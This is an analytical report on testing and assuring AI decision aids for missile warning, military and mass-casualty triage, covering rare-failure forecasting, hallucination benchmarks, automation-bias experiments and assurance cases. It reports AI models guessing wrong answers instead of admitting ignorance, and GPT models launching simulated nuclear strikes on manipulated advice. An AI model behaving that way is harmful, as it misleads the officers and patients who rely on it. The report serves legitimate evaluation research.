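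Suppose that the worst 1% of prompts have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the prompts become ten times rarer. Extending the straight line gives exponents of size 2.25 for the worst 0.01% and about 1.69 for the worst 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the dangerous answer about once in 49 attempts.

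Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues' method fits its line to only ten prompts, so a different test set can change the forecast considerably.

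The forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. A military could meet this condition for routine work by drawing test prompts from its own logs. But a nuclear attack differs in kind from a routine alert, so a line fitted to routine alerts may not hold for one.

Later research has mostly estimated rare behaviour by methods other than extrapolation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. It lists only Jones and colleagues for forecasts by extrapolation and mentions no independent check of those forecasts on newer models.

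Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Their method generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, produces variations on them and repeats the process. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the final set count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They applied the method to ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations.

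Eshra and colleagues looked for modest failures, such as answers that were far too long and, in the open models, answers that repeated themselves. Their estimates also varied substantially with how the program generated its prompts. They therefore say that their figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a failure will occur in use.

### Testing whether a model admits ignorance

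A language model that lacks a fact can still write a fluent answer. To test for this, a developer could take 100 cases that the aid handles correctly and make three versions of each:

- the complete file
- the file without an input that the answer depends on
- the file without an irrelevant input

A good aid answers the first and third versions and reports that it doesn't have enough information to answer the second. The first and third are necessary because an aid that always declined to answer would do perfectly on the second. Sometimes the right response is a partial answer, such as the direction of a radioactive plume without a dose.

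The company Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions to measure a related tendency, which is how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Date |
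|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| Command A+ | 14% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The figures for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual accuracy. High accuracy evidently doesn't ensure that a model will decline to answer when it lacks the information. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 59% means it answers about 24% of all questions wrongly, while a rate of 4% would mean fewer than 2%.

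The rate can change quickly between model versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test whenever they replaced the model in an aid.

These questions test a model's recall, whereas an emergency aid mostly works from the documents and sensor data it receives. How often a model guesses about obscure facts may therefore not predict whether it will detect a missing radar feed. The benchmark is a reason to run the missing-input test on the aid's own files, but it cannot replace that test.

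### What the designers allow

A search covers only the conditions its designers allow. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, a pilot could manoeuvre against the advice for the first few seconds but then always complied, and the sensors had no noise. However long it ran, the algorithm could not have produced a crew that kept following a controller instead, as the Tupolev's crew did. The wider test programme included the SA01 encounters because engineers had learned about that weakness from real events.

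Fault injection would probably have found one of the failure types seen in earlier warning and combat systems, the component fault at NORAD in June 1980. An engineer who changed digits in the outgoing messages would have made false missile warnings appear at SAC, even without suspecting a particular chip.

Stress testing would probably have found the missing inputs too, if testers had cut off SPEEDI's instrument data during a drill or shut down Link 16 on USS Gettysburg. Testers can inject stale data almost as easily. They could have put an outdated entry into a copy of the US target database to see whether anything flagged it, though this would not have shown which real entries were out of date.

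Before November 1979, NORAD might have discovered the danger of contaminated input by feeding a test scenario into a completely separate copy of its display. The equivalent test for the chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo is to give it a manifest with the cargo description removed.

Adaptive stress testing might have caught Patriot's faulty classification by varying the descent of a returning jet until the software labelled it a missile, but only if the simulator had included friendly jets. Similarly, a search could have found the sun angle behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983 only if its simulator had included reflected sunlight.

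None of these methods would have found the display problem on USS Vincennes by changing inputs alone, because the crew misread accurate data.

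## Drills and experiments with people who use the advice

A test can reveal misreadings like those on USS Vincennes only if people take part in it. A decision aid is useful only if the person using it reaches a good decision, so validation has to cover both together.

### Joint accuracy

Suppose officers working alone judge 850 of 1,000 alerts correctly, and an aid judges 900 correctly. Each alert is either real or false. When the officers use the aid, they reject 10% of its correct advice and follow 80% of its errors:

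| | Alerts | Officers follow the advice | Officers reject it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 900 | 810 | 90 | 810 |
| Aid is wrong | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 830 |

Together they get 830 alerts right, fewer than either would alone. In general, their joint accuracy is

ac + (1 − a)e

where a is the aid's accuracy, c is the share of its correct advice that users follow, and e is the share of its errors that they catch.

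Users improve on the aid only if they catch more errors than they add by rejecting correct advice, which gets harder as aids improve. An aid that is right 99% of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 alerts. A user who rejects 2% of its correct advice adds about 20 errors, and so does worse than the aid alone even if they catch all 10.

The count treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a commander might accept many needless checks to avoid one response to a false alarm. Testers therefore need to measure c and e separately for reports of an attack and for all-clears.

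### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from either a human or an AI. They also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

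Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. It would be worrying if a short introductory course moved officers from the first group into the second. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign it at random. Horowitz and Kahn used a large sample and registered their hypotheses in advance, but the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

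A much smaller experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, put 113 participants in a position closer to Stanislav Petrov's during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. They went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

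Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

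| Group | Participants who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI reliable in the earlier crises | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI clearly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

The thesis summary gives only percentages, but these counts fit them and the total of 113. The difference between the first two groups amounts to eight people. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 5 to 41 percentage points. The advice probably did sway people, but the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly.

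The results also call for caution because about two thirds of the participants had no significant relevant expertise, and the results came from a single test crisis. No group received the same bad advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to any adviser who sounded confident, rather than specifically to a machine.

The third group's result is the most useful for training, because seeing the AI fail once seems to have removed the effect. But the fifth crisis contained only a false warning, so it could show that these participants caught more errors (a higher e), but not whether they would also have ignored a correct warning that the indicators didn't yet support (a lower c). A fair test of this training would include both kinds of warning.

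The thesis also ran two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in place of the participants, with ten runs per group. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis without advice. With advice from the previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date, but a developer who wants a second model to check the first should test whether it also defers to what it reads.

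### Late feedback

Participants in the thesis experiment learned the outcome of each crisis immediately, whereas users of real aids often learn it much later or never. An officer who receives a false missile alert will know within the hour that no missile landed, but an analyst who accepts an aid's assessment of an adversary's intentions may never find out whether it was right.

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 20 uses and its user learns the truth in one case out of ten. The user then discovers an error once in 200 uses on average. After 50 uses, the aid will have made two or three errors on average, but there is a 78% chance that the user has discovered none. With immediate feedback, that chance would be 8%. Most users who rarely learn the truth would therefore resemble the group that had seen only good advice, even though their aid was wrong as often as the aid of users with immediate feedback.

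An experiment could test whether the timing of feedback affects how carefully people check the advice. One group would learn the outcomes at once, another weeks later and a third never, and all three would then receive advice containing a planted error. Without this comparison, a trial that gives instant feedback may make users look more careful than they will be in real use.

### A randomised comparison of triage rules

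Triage researchers can run trials more easily than nuclear researchers because one person can sort many simulated patients in an hour. *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms* (Stuby, Fehlmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two triage rules at a Swiss conference in September 2023. Sieve is a simple rule based on walking, breathing, circulation and consciousness. SwissPre, which most Swiss regions had just adopted, adds other checks, including one for smoke inhalation.

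The researchers randomly assigned 71 health workers, most of them paramedics, to one rule or the other and analysed the results of 67. Participants had at most five minutes with their rule before using it to sort 30 simulated fire victims on a computer. The reference answers came from a model of the heart, lungs and brain that calculates how an untreated patient deteriorates. A patient belonged in the top category if the model predicted death within an hour.

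This avoids a problem with hospital records, which cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. But the answers are only as good as the model, which prehospital experts validated, so this approach still relies on their judgement.

Participants using Sieve got an average of 17.1 patients right, and those using SwissPre got 15.5, a difference of 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.8). Both rules took about a minute and a half per patient.

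Stuby and colleagues call the difference modest, and it depends on how they define urgency. The difference was the same size when they counted deaths within 90 minutes but disappeared when they counted deaths within 120 minutes. None of the patients had stridor, a harsh breathing noise that counts as an emergency under SwissPre but is not part of Sieve, so the trial left out a case where SwissPre, the more complex rule, might have done better. Having only five minutes to prepare probably also hurt SwissPre more than Sieve.

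Trained people with a written rule in front of them were right only 52% to 57% of the time. The score doesn't show whether they misapplied the rules or the rules gave wrong answers. It also penalizes missing a dying patient the same as rushing a stable one to the front.

The design would suit a test of an AI aid, with one group using the aid and the other using Sieve. Sixty-seven people were enough to find a difference of about five percentage points because each made 30 decisions. A wargame that yields one success or failure per team would need about 1,600 teams in each group to detect a difference that small. However, everyone in the Swiss trial sorted the same 30 patients, and the other method might have done better with a different set.

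### A hospital exercise in Heidelberg

A computer trial leaves out the noise, the queues and the colleagues. In *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, von der Forst, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) studied a full-scale exercise at Heidelberg University Hospital, where 91 actors played the victims of a boiler explosion. Staff came in from home after the alarm, and the first patient arrived 40 minutes later. Location tags on patients and staff recorded where everyone went and how long they stayed, so nobody had to time them by hand.

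Triage had two stages. Emergency nurses sorted patients at a glance in the driveway, and then a surgeon and an anaesthetist examined each patient using the hospital's written algorithm. The researchers compared both decisions with the category in each actor's script, for the 69 patients they managed to track:

| | Nurses, first look | Doctors, with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 (76.8%) | 52 (75.4%) |
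| Red patients ranked too low | 7 | 8 |
| Yellow patients ranked too low | 7 | 7 |
| Yellow patients ranked too high | 2 | 2 |

The second stage took an average of 159 seconds per patient and was no more accurate than the first. An AI aid that matched the doctors' 75% would therefore have been only about as good as a nurse's quick look at the patient.

The doctors ranked nearly 40% of the most urgent (red) patients too low, if about 30% of the 69 patients were red, as the script called for. That would be eight of 21 red patients. Von der Forst and colleagues report undertriage of 11.6% for red patients because they divide the eight by all 69 patients.

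The exercise did reveal one clear fault that the hospital can correct. Six of the seven yellow patients whom the doctors ranked too low had blast injuries with deafness and bleeding from the ear. The researchers found no such pattern among the red patients. They suggest that some staff may have departed from the algorithm or that some actors were unconvincing. If the acting was at fault, the drill itself caused some of the errors.

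Another exercise they cite had the opposite problem. Before training, its experienced group sorted 54% of patients correctly and overtriaged 38%, compared with 3% overtriaged in Heidelberg. Published drill results vary too much to give a developer a single human score to beat.

### Timings from Nice

Doctors recorded triage times during the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, which allows a rare comparison between a drill and a real event. Von der Forst and colleagues cite an average of 147 seconds per patient in Nice, for 25 red and 44 yellow patients. In the Heidelberg drill, doctors took an average of 59 seconds to triage patients they tagged red and 173 seconds for those they tagged yellow. With the same mix of patients as Nice, the Heidelberg average would have been about 132 seconds.

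The 15-second gap could easily be chance, since times in Nice varied widely between patients. It could also come from differences in procedure or in when timing started and stopped. The drill seems to have reproduced the pace of real triage fairly well, but the times don't measure whether doctors in Nice were as accurate as those in Heidelberg.

### The DARPA robot contest

The DARPA Triage Challenge ran a data contest using hospital records and also sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters with actors and manikins. The robots had to find casualties and assess their injuries without touching them.

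In 2025 the teams faced an aircraft crash and a night ambush, with smoke, darkness and explosion sounds. The results in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* show how much the setting mattered:

| Team | Place in the aircraft crash | Place in the night ambush |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 1st (536 points) | 4th (192 points) |
| RoboScout | 2nd (383 points) | 3rd (247 points) |
| PRONTO | 3rd (321 points) | 6th (162 points) |
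| Coordinated Robotics | 4th (267 points) | 1st (279 points) |
| UAS-DTU | 6th (109 points) | 2nd (278 points) |

A buyer who had seen only one of the two courses would have had little idea which system would do best on the other.

The scoring encouraged guessing. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a robot gained four points for correctly reporting whether a casualty had severe bleeding and lost two for getting it wrong. A coin toss would earn one point on average, so a robot that couldn't see the casualty properly did better to guess than to leave the answer blank, even though a medic would prefer no answer to a guess.

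DARPA (2025) reports that the same event included the contest's first exercise in which robot teams and medics looked for casualties together. Such teamwork then decided the grand prize in November 2026. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), teams first took four separate tests, on finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. The best four teams that met the other requirements moved on to courses with medics.

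On these courses the robots had a ten-minute start. Medics then entered, guided by the team's display, and casualties with life-threatening injuries began to deteriorate, each with a set time of death. The score had five parts:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics reached in time | 20% |
| Speed and accuracy of the robots in locating casualties | 25% |
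| Speed and accuracy of the robots' first triage | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15% |
| Correct choices for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

Teams also received 15 extra points if their robots operated without human control for at least 60% of the run. This bonus could outweigh a large difference in lives saved. If medics using one team's system reached nine of ten dying casualties and medics using another's reached three, the first team would gain only 12 points from the difference.

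A casualty counted as treated if a medic arrived early enough, so the score did not measure whether the medic made the right medical decision. It also did not compare the result with medics working alone. A team whose robots reported well could win even if its display slowed the medics down. DARPA could measure the benefit by sending similar medics through the same course without robots.

The final still rewarded guessing about evacuation priorities, because a missing answer lowered the score as much as a wrong one. The semi-final counted only the better of each team's two day runs and the better of its two night runs. A system that worked half the time would have a 56% chance of at least one good run in both conditions, compared with 25% if it had only one attempt at each.

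RoboScout beat the other finalist in a single championship run, which is weak evidence that the same team would win the next one. Violante describes the scene as an open-air market after a tornado, with 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings, basements and cars and others wandering around asking for help. DARPA's page on the final still listed no scores in late November.

Actors also limit what such a contest can test. DARPA defined severe bleeding by visible signs, such as pooling blood or blood on at least four parts of the body. This definition suits a camera but excludes a casualty who is bleeding internally and looks well. A healthy actor can imitate gasping but not the pulse of someone who has lost two litres of blood. A robot that learned to detect injuries from actors might therefore rely too heavily on make-up and acting.

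### What drills leave out

Drills can produce time pressure, but it is less clear that they produce fear. After the Heidelberg exercise, staff rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, and the average total was 66.7. von der Forst and colleagues consider this high because the middle half of medical studies report scores between 39 and 61. But their total seems to be the sum of six ratings of up to 20 each, so the maximum would be 120. On the usual 100-point scale, the score would be about 56, which is within that range. Nobody in the exercise had to walk past a dying person, and the staff reported little frustration.

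Lower workload in a test of an aid can be a good or a bad sign. In a simulated disaster that the Heidelberg researchers cite, a group with AI support reported a significantly lower workload than a group without it. The AI may have freed people to think, or it may have led them to stop checking, and testers could find out which only by planting errors and seeing whether people caught them. People's ratings of their own performance can't replace that test. The Heidelberg staff rated their teamwork at about 80%, while a quarter of the tracked patients were in the wrong category.

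It is hard to surprise volunteers in an experiment. The Heidelberg staff volunteered, and volunteers may be more motivated or experienced than their colleagues. Participants in an experiment on automation bias also know that someone is studying their decisions, so they may look harder for a trick.

Long quiet periods are probably the hardest condition to reproduce. The thesis experiment presented five nuclear crises in a few minutes, but a warning officer may serve for years without seeing a serious one. An officer whose aid has been right every day for three years has had far more time to come to trust it than a participant whose aid was right in the last four scenarios. The officer may also have forgotten how to work without it.

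Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss during ordinary work. Triage staff could practise on occasional simulated patients in the same way. The method would be much more dangerous for missile warning, because it would deliberately put a false attack on a live display, as NORAD did by accident in November 1979. Testing officers in a separate training room avoids that danger, but they would know that a test is coming.

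Drills with users could still have exposed some of the earlier failures. Researchers could have given half of their test crews the Vincennes displays and the other half a screen that clearly showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, then counted each group's misreadings. They could also have planted misclassifications to test how readily Patriot crews accepted the computer's label.

### From drills to real events

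The little evidence on whether drills predict performance in real emergencies suggests that accuracy falls as conditions become more realistic. A Berlin algorithm, largely the same as the Heidelberg one, did better on standardised written cases than in full-scale exercises. Medics at the California train crash also tagged a much smaller share of victims correctly than responders had in drills, although the studies measured accuracy differently.

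A lower score in real events would matter less if the people and aids that did best in drills also did best in disasters. Testing this would require drill scores and real results for the same teams. To detect a moderately strong correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 hospitals that had each held a scored exercise and then faced a real disaster. Heidelberg holds a large exercise every five years, and most hospitals never face a disaster on that scale.

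Hospitals that practise often are likely to differ from others in funding, staffing and leadership, so if they cope better with a real attack, the exercises may not be the reason. A more practical study would compare medics' drill scores with their decisions on busy nights in ordinary emergency departments, where researchers could collect hundreds of cases within months. It could show whether drills predict performance under moderate pressure. A drill that didn't predict even that would be a poor guide to performance in a disaster.

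## Combining the evidence into a case for use

A developer may have results from fault injection, replays, simulated crises and drills, and still not know whether they justify using the aid. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and defence settle this with an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes the usual form of a case as a tree. A claim about the system is at the top, sub-claims that together support it are below, and evidence such as test reports is at the bottom. A good case also records reasons for doubt, which the paper calls defeaters. A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak, for example because there were too few tests, or that a claim is false, for example because the aid failed a test.

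The top claim has to name the use, because a claim that an aid "is reliable" is too vague to test. A tester can check, for example, whether the aid flags at least 99% of faulty sensors within ten seconds of a missile alert.

### Two aids for one missile alert

Suppose a command post is considering two aids. A sensor checker flags readings that probably come from a faulty instrument. A response adviser recommends what to do about the alert, such as waiting, raising readiness or launching the bombers. Each developer claims that officers will make better decisions with the aid than without it, which requires at least five sub-claims:

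| Sub-claim | Evidence for the sensor checker | Evidence for the response adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answers are right | Testers caused the faults themselves | Experts disagree, and nobody sees the results of the options not taken |
| The test cases resemble real alerts | Recorded sensor data and a list of known faults | Invented crises and a few past ones, none with a nuclear attack |
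| The aid is right often enough | Thousands of injected faults | Tests of consistency and of invented facts, but not of whether the advice is good |
| Inputs, messages and displays work | Fault injection in the whole system | The same |
| Officers use the aid well | Drills with planted errors | Drills can show whether officers follow planted bad advice, but not whether following the aid's usual advice helps |

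The case for the response adviser fails in the first row. Tests can show whether it gives the same advice every time and detects when two sensors contradict each other. These tests would rule out some bad aids, but an aid could pass them all and still recommend the wrong response.

The sensor checker's case has gaps too. A list of known faults would not have included the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. The checker could also wrongly flag a working sensor during a real attack and lead officers to ignore it. The developer should record both doubts in the case.

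Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

which is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose the sensor checker flags all of 500 injected faults. An aid that misses 1 fault in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of doing so, and an aid that misses 1 in 50 would have a chance of about 0.004%. The measure for telling these two apart is almost 1. Now suppose the response adviser recommends restraint in 95 of 100 simulated crises. If a wise adviser and a merely timid one were equally likely to do that, the measure would be zero.

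A long chain of sub-claims also weakens a case. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the five, and the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the developer is only 50% confident in the response adviser's reference answers, confidence in the top claim falls to 41%. Bloomfield and Rushby use such figures mainly to find the weakest part of a case. They cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence, all of which could give implausible results.

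### When methods support each other

Two methods support each other if they are unlikely to miss the same problem. Fault injection can test faults that have never happened, but only those engineers can imagine, while replaying recorded data can test past conditions that no engineer would have imagined. If fault injection misses 20% of dangerous conditions and replay misses 30%, and the misses are independent, both methods miss only 6%. But if engineers pick the recordings by looking for faults already on their list, replay adds little, and both may miss close to 20%.

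For crisis advice, the same experts often write the scenarios and judge the answers. Suppose they all believe that a certain adversary backs down when threatened. Their scenarios will then have it back down, their reference answers will recommend threats, and an aid that recommends threats will score well even if the belief is wrong. Adding more scenarios from the same experts would make the score more precise but no more trustworthy.

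Leo Keay's simulations of wars between the United States and China show how hard it is to avoid such overlap. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay's paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at stake. Keay treats a similar conclusion from exercises with human players as corroboration. But Keay had also used insights from human exercises to design the simulations, and had given the model material from wargames. Unless those were different games, the results agree partly because the simulations drew on the same exercises used to corroborate them.

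### The Nimrod safety case

An assurance case can also become a substitute for thinking about danger. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel, most likely an overflow from air-to-air refuelling, had ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, completed the year before.

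*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined what went wrong with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the case and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard. A Ministry of Defence team later rated that hazard as tolerable. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the case and very few people there knew it existed.

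According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed because engineers had added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the earlier flights had tested a different configuration. An AI aid's good record has the same weakness if the vendor has since replaced the model.

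Haddon-Cave wanted the military to write its own short "risk cases", with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He meant the new name to stop writers from assuming at the outset that the equipment was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement that December. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

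### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for doubts a required part of the case. For each doubt, which they call a defeater, the developer has to show that it is mistaken, change the system to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt that someone has consciously accepted. If the argument relies on a list of hazards, the developer also needs evidence that the list is complete.

A separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the system is not fit for use. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the response adviser, the missing reference answers would probably be enough.

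The method also makes developers word their claims more carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim has to be that it passed N in succession and that testers saw no other failures.

These rules would have made the Nimrod's open hazards hard to overlook. But they might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team did make a decision about the fire hazard and got it wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves users to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Srivastava and Sah argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) that organisations should set the confidence they require in advance, and set it higher where safety is at stake. Otherwise a commander who wants the aid can lower the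 requirement to whatever the evidence supports.

There is little evidence on how well Assurance 2.0 itself works. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and in research projects, and hoped to see it applied to significant modern systems. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes that Bloomfield's company, Adelard, develops software for writing assurance cases. He therefore has an interest in the method's success.

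### After approval

An aid can be approved for limited use at first. In shadow running, the aid operates on live data and a computer records its output, but nobody acts on it. Piedmont Airlines' flights with hidden collision-warning displays were an early example.

A missile-warning aid in shadow running would soon process many routine alerts. At the US rate of about 2,500 a year in 1979 and 1980, a year without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the aid's false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 800 alerts. Thirty days would support only about 1 in 70. Neither period would show whether the aid can detect a real attack or how officers would react to its advice. For a response adviser, shadow running shows how often it disagrees with the officers, but not which of them is right. Engineers must also keep the recorded output separate from the live display, because a test scenario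 reached live displays at NORAD in 1979 and caused a false warning of attack.

The next step could be to give each aid a narrow role. A command post might let the sensor checker flag a reading for a second look but never remove a warning from the screen. The checker could then waste officers' time, but it would be less likely to hide an attack. The response adviser might only list the options that standing orders allow and point out which sensors give conflicting readings. Testers can check both of the adviser's tasks against known answers.

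Stop conditions state in advance when users must switch the aid off, for example when it loses an essential input. They can also cover a gradual decline in accuracy. Suppose the command post approved a sensor checker that wrongly flags 1% of working sensors, and each month it reviews 200 of the checker's decisions on working sensors. It should expect two wrong flags a month. If it suspends the checker whenever a month has seven or more, it will do so needlessly about once in 200 months while the error rate stays at 1%. If the rate rises to 5%, the command post has a nearly 90% chance of suspending the checker in the first month. Officers also have to practise without the aid, or switching it off during an alert may do more harm than leaving it on.

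An organisation learns more from an aid in service if it prepares to collect the evidence. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model at random, so that it could compare patients treated with and without it, and logged every case in which a doctor overruled it. Only this hospital can defend its decision to keep the model, because the second has no evidence beyond the accuracy figure.

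Developers have to review the case for use after each model update. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a team that used the previous version of a system to check its method of judging test answers. If the requirements have changed since then, that check may be worthless. Developers therefore have to rerun the old tests and also ask whether those tests still fit what the aid does.

### British and US rules

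Britain requires several of these steps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires teams to define the conditions in which an AI system has approval to operate and to show that it behaves safely outside them. Teams must also monitor the system in use and, after an update, test both old and new behaviour. An expert should check the system's output when it supports important or risky decisions, but this may be impossible in a ten-minute alert. The ministry forbids the use of a system if the problems of assuring it present too much risk, though it doesn't list any such systems. The ministry also calls the rules an "aiming point", because many of the tools for applying them were still in development.

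The United States has put more weight on speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said some of the office's work was redundant and did not help the Pentagon deploy systems quickly. A review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff said they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well.

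The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires vendors to make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, as quoted in a law firm's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026). The strategy lists testing among possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracting law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for the rules the board can waive.

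In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which makes assurance one of four pillars of national-security AI. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help keep test results valid, because a vendor could not quietly replace the tested model. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. Their criticism is fair with regard to running the tests, although the memorandum does specify who must write the methods.

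### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks". If an aid would prevent mistakes, people will keep making them for as long as it is delayed. Even Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, though they add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

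The harm from delaying an aid depends on how often people need it. In an air campaign with hundreds of strikes a day, a three-month delay could lead to many deaths if the aid reduces errors. An emergency that happens about once in ten years has only about a 2.5% chance of falling within those three months. Speed therefore matters least for the rarest emergencies, unless a war or crisis has made one more likely. Daily use also produces evidence quickly, if someone collects it, while a fault in a rarely used aid may go unnoticed for years.

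Shadow running can ease the conflict between speed and rigour, because a military could install a new model within 30 days and still wait before acting on its advice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence projects, aims to ease the same conflict by having evidence collected from the start of development and continuing after the system enters service.

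### The comparison with unaided humans

Supporters of an aid can argue that it only has to do better than people deciding alone, not be proven safe. JSP 936 allows a version of this argument where AI replaces human decisions. The argument is strong in a nuclear crisis, because no officer or president has a record of handling real attacks either. Keay adds that nuclear strategy has always relied on a few crises and limited wargames, so refusing to use AI for analysis is also risky.

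The right comparison is between people with the aid and people without it, because a person using the aid can do worse than either the person or the aid alone. Researchers can make this comparison for triage in a drill.

The lower standard doesn't help much for a response adviser. Researchers still can't tell whether officers decide better with the aid, because they don't know which decisions were better. If nobody knows how well officers or the aid would do in a real attack, the aid might be much better or much worse. Not knowing how well officers perform is a good reason to study their performance, but it isn't evidence for the aid.

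### One model in every command post

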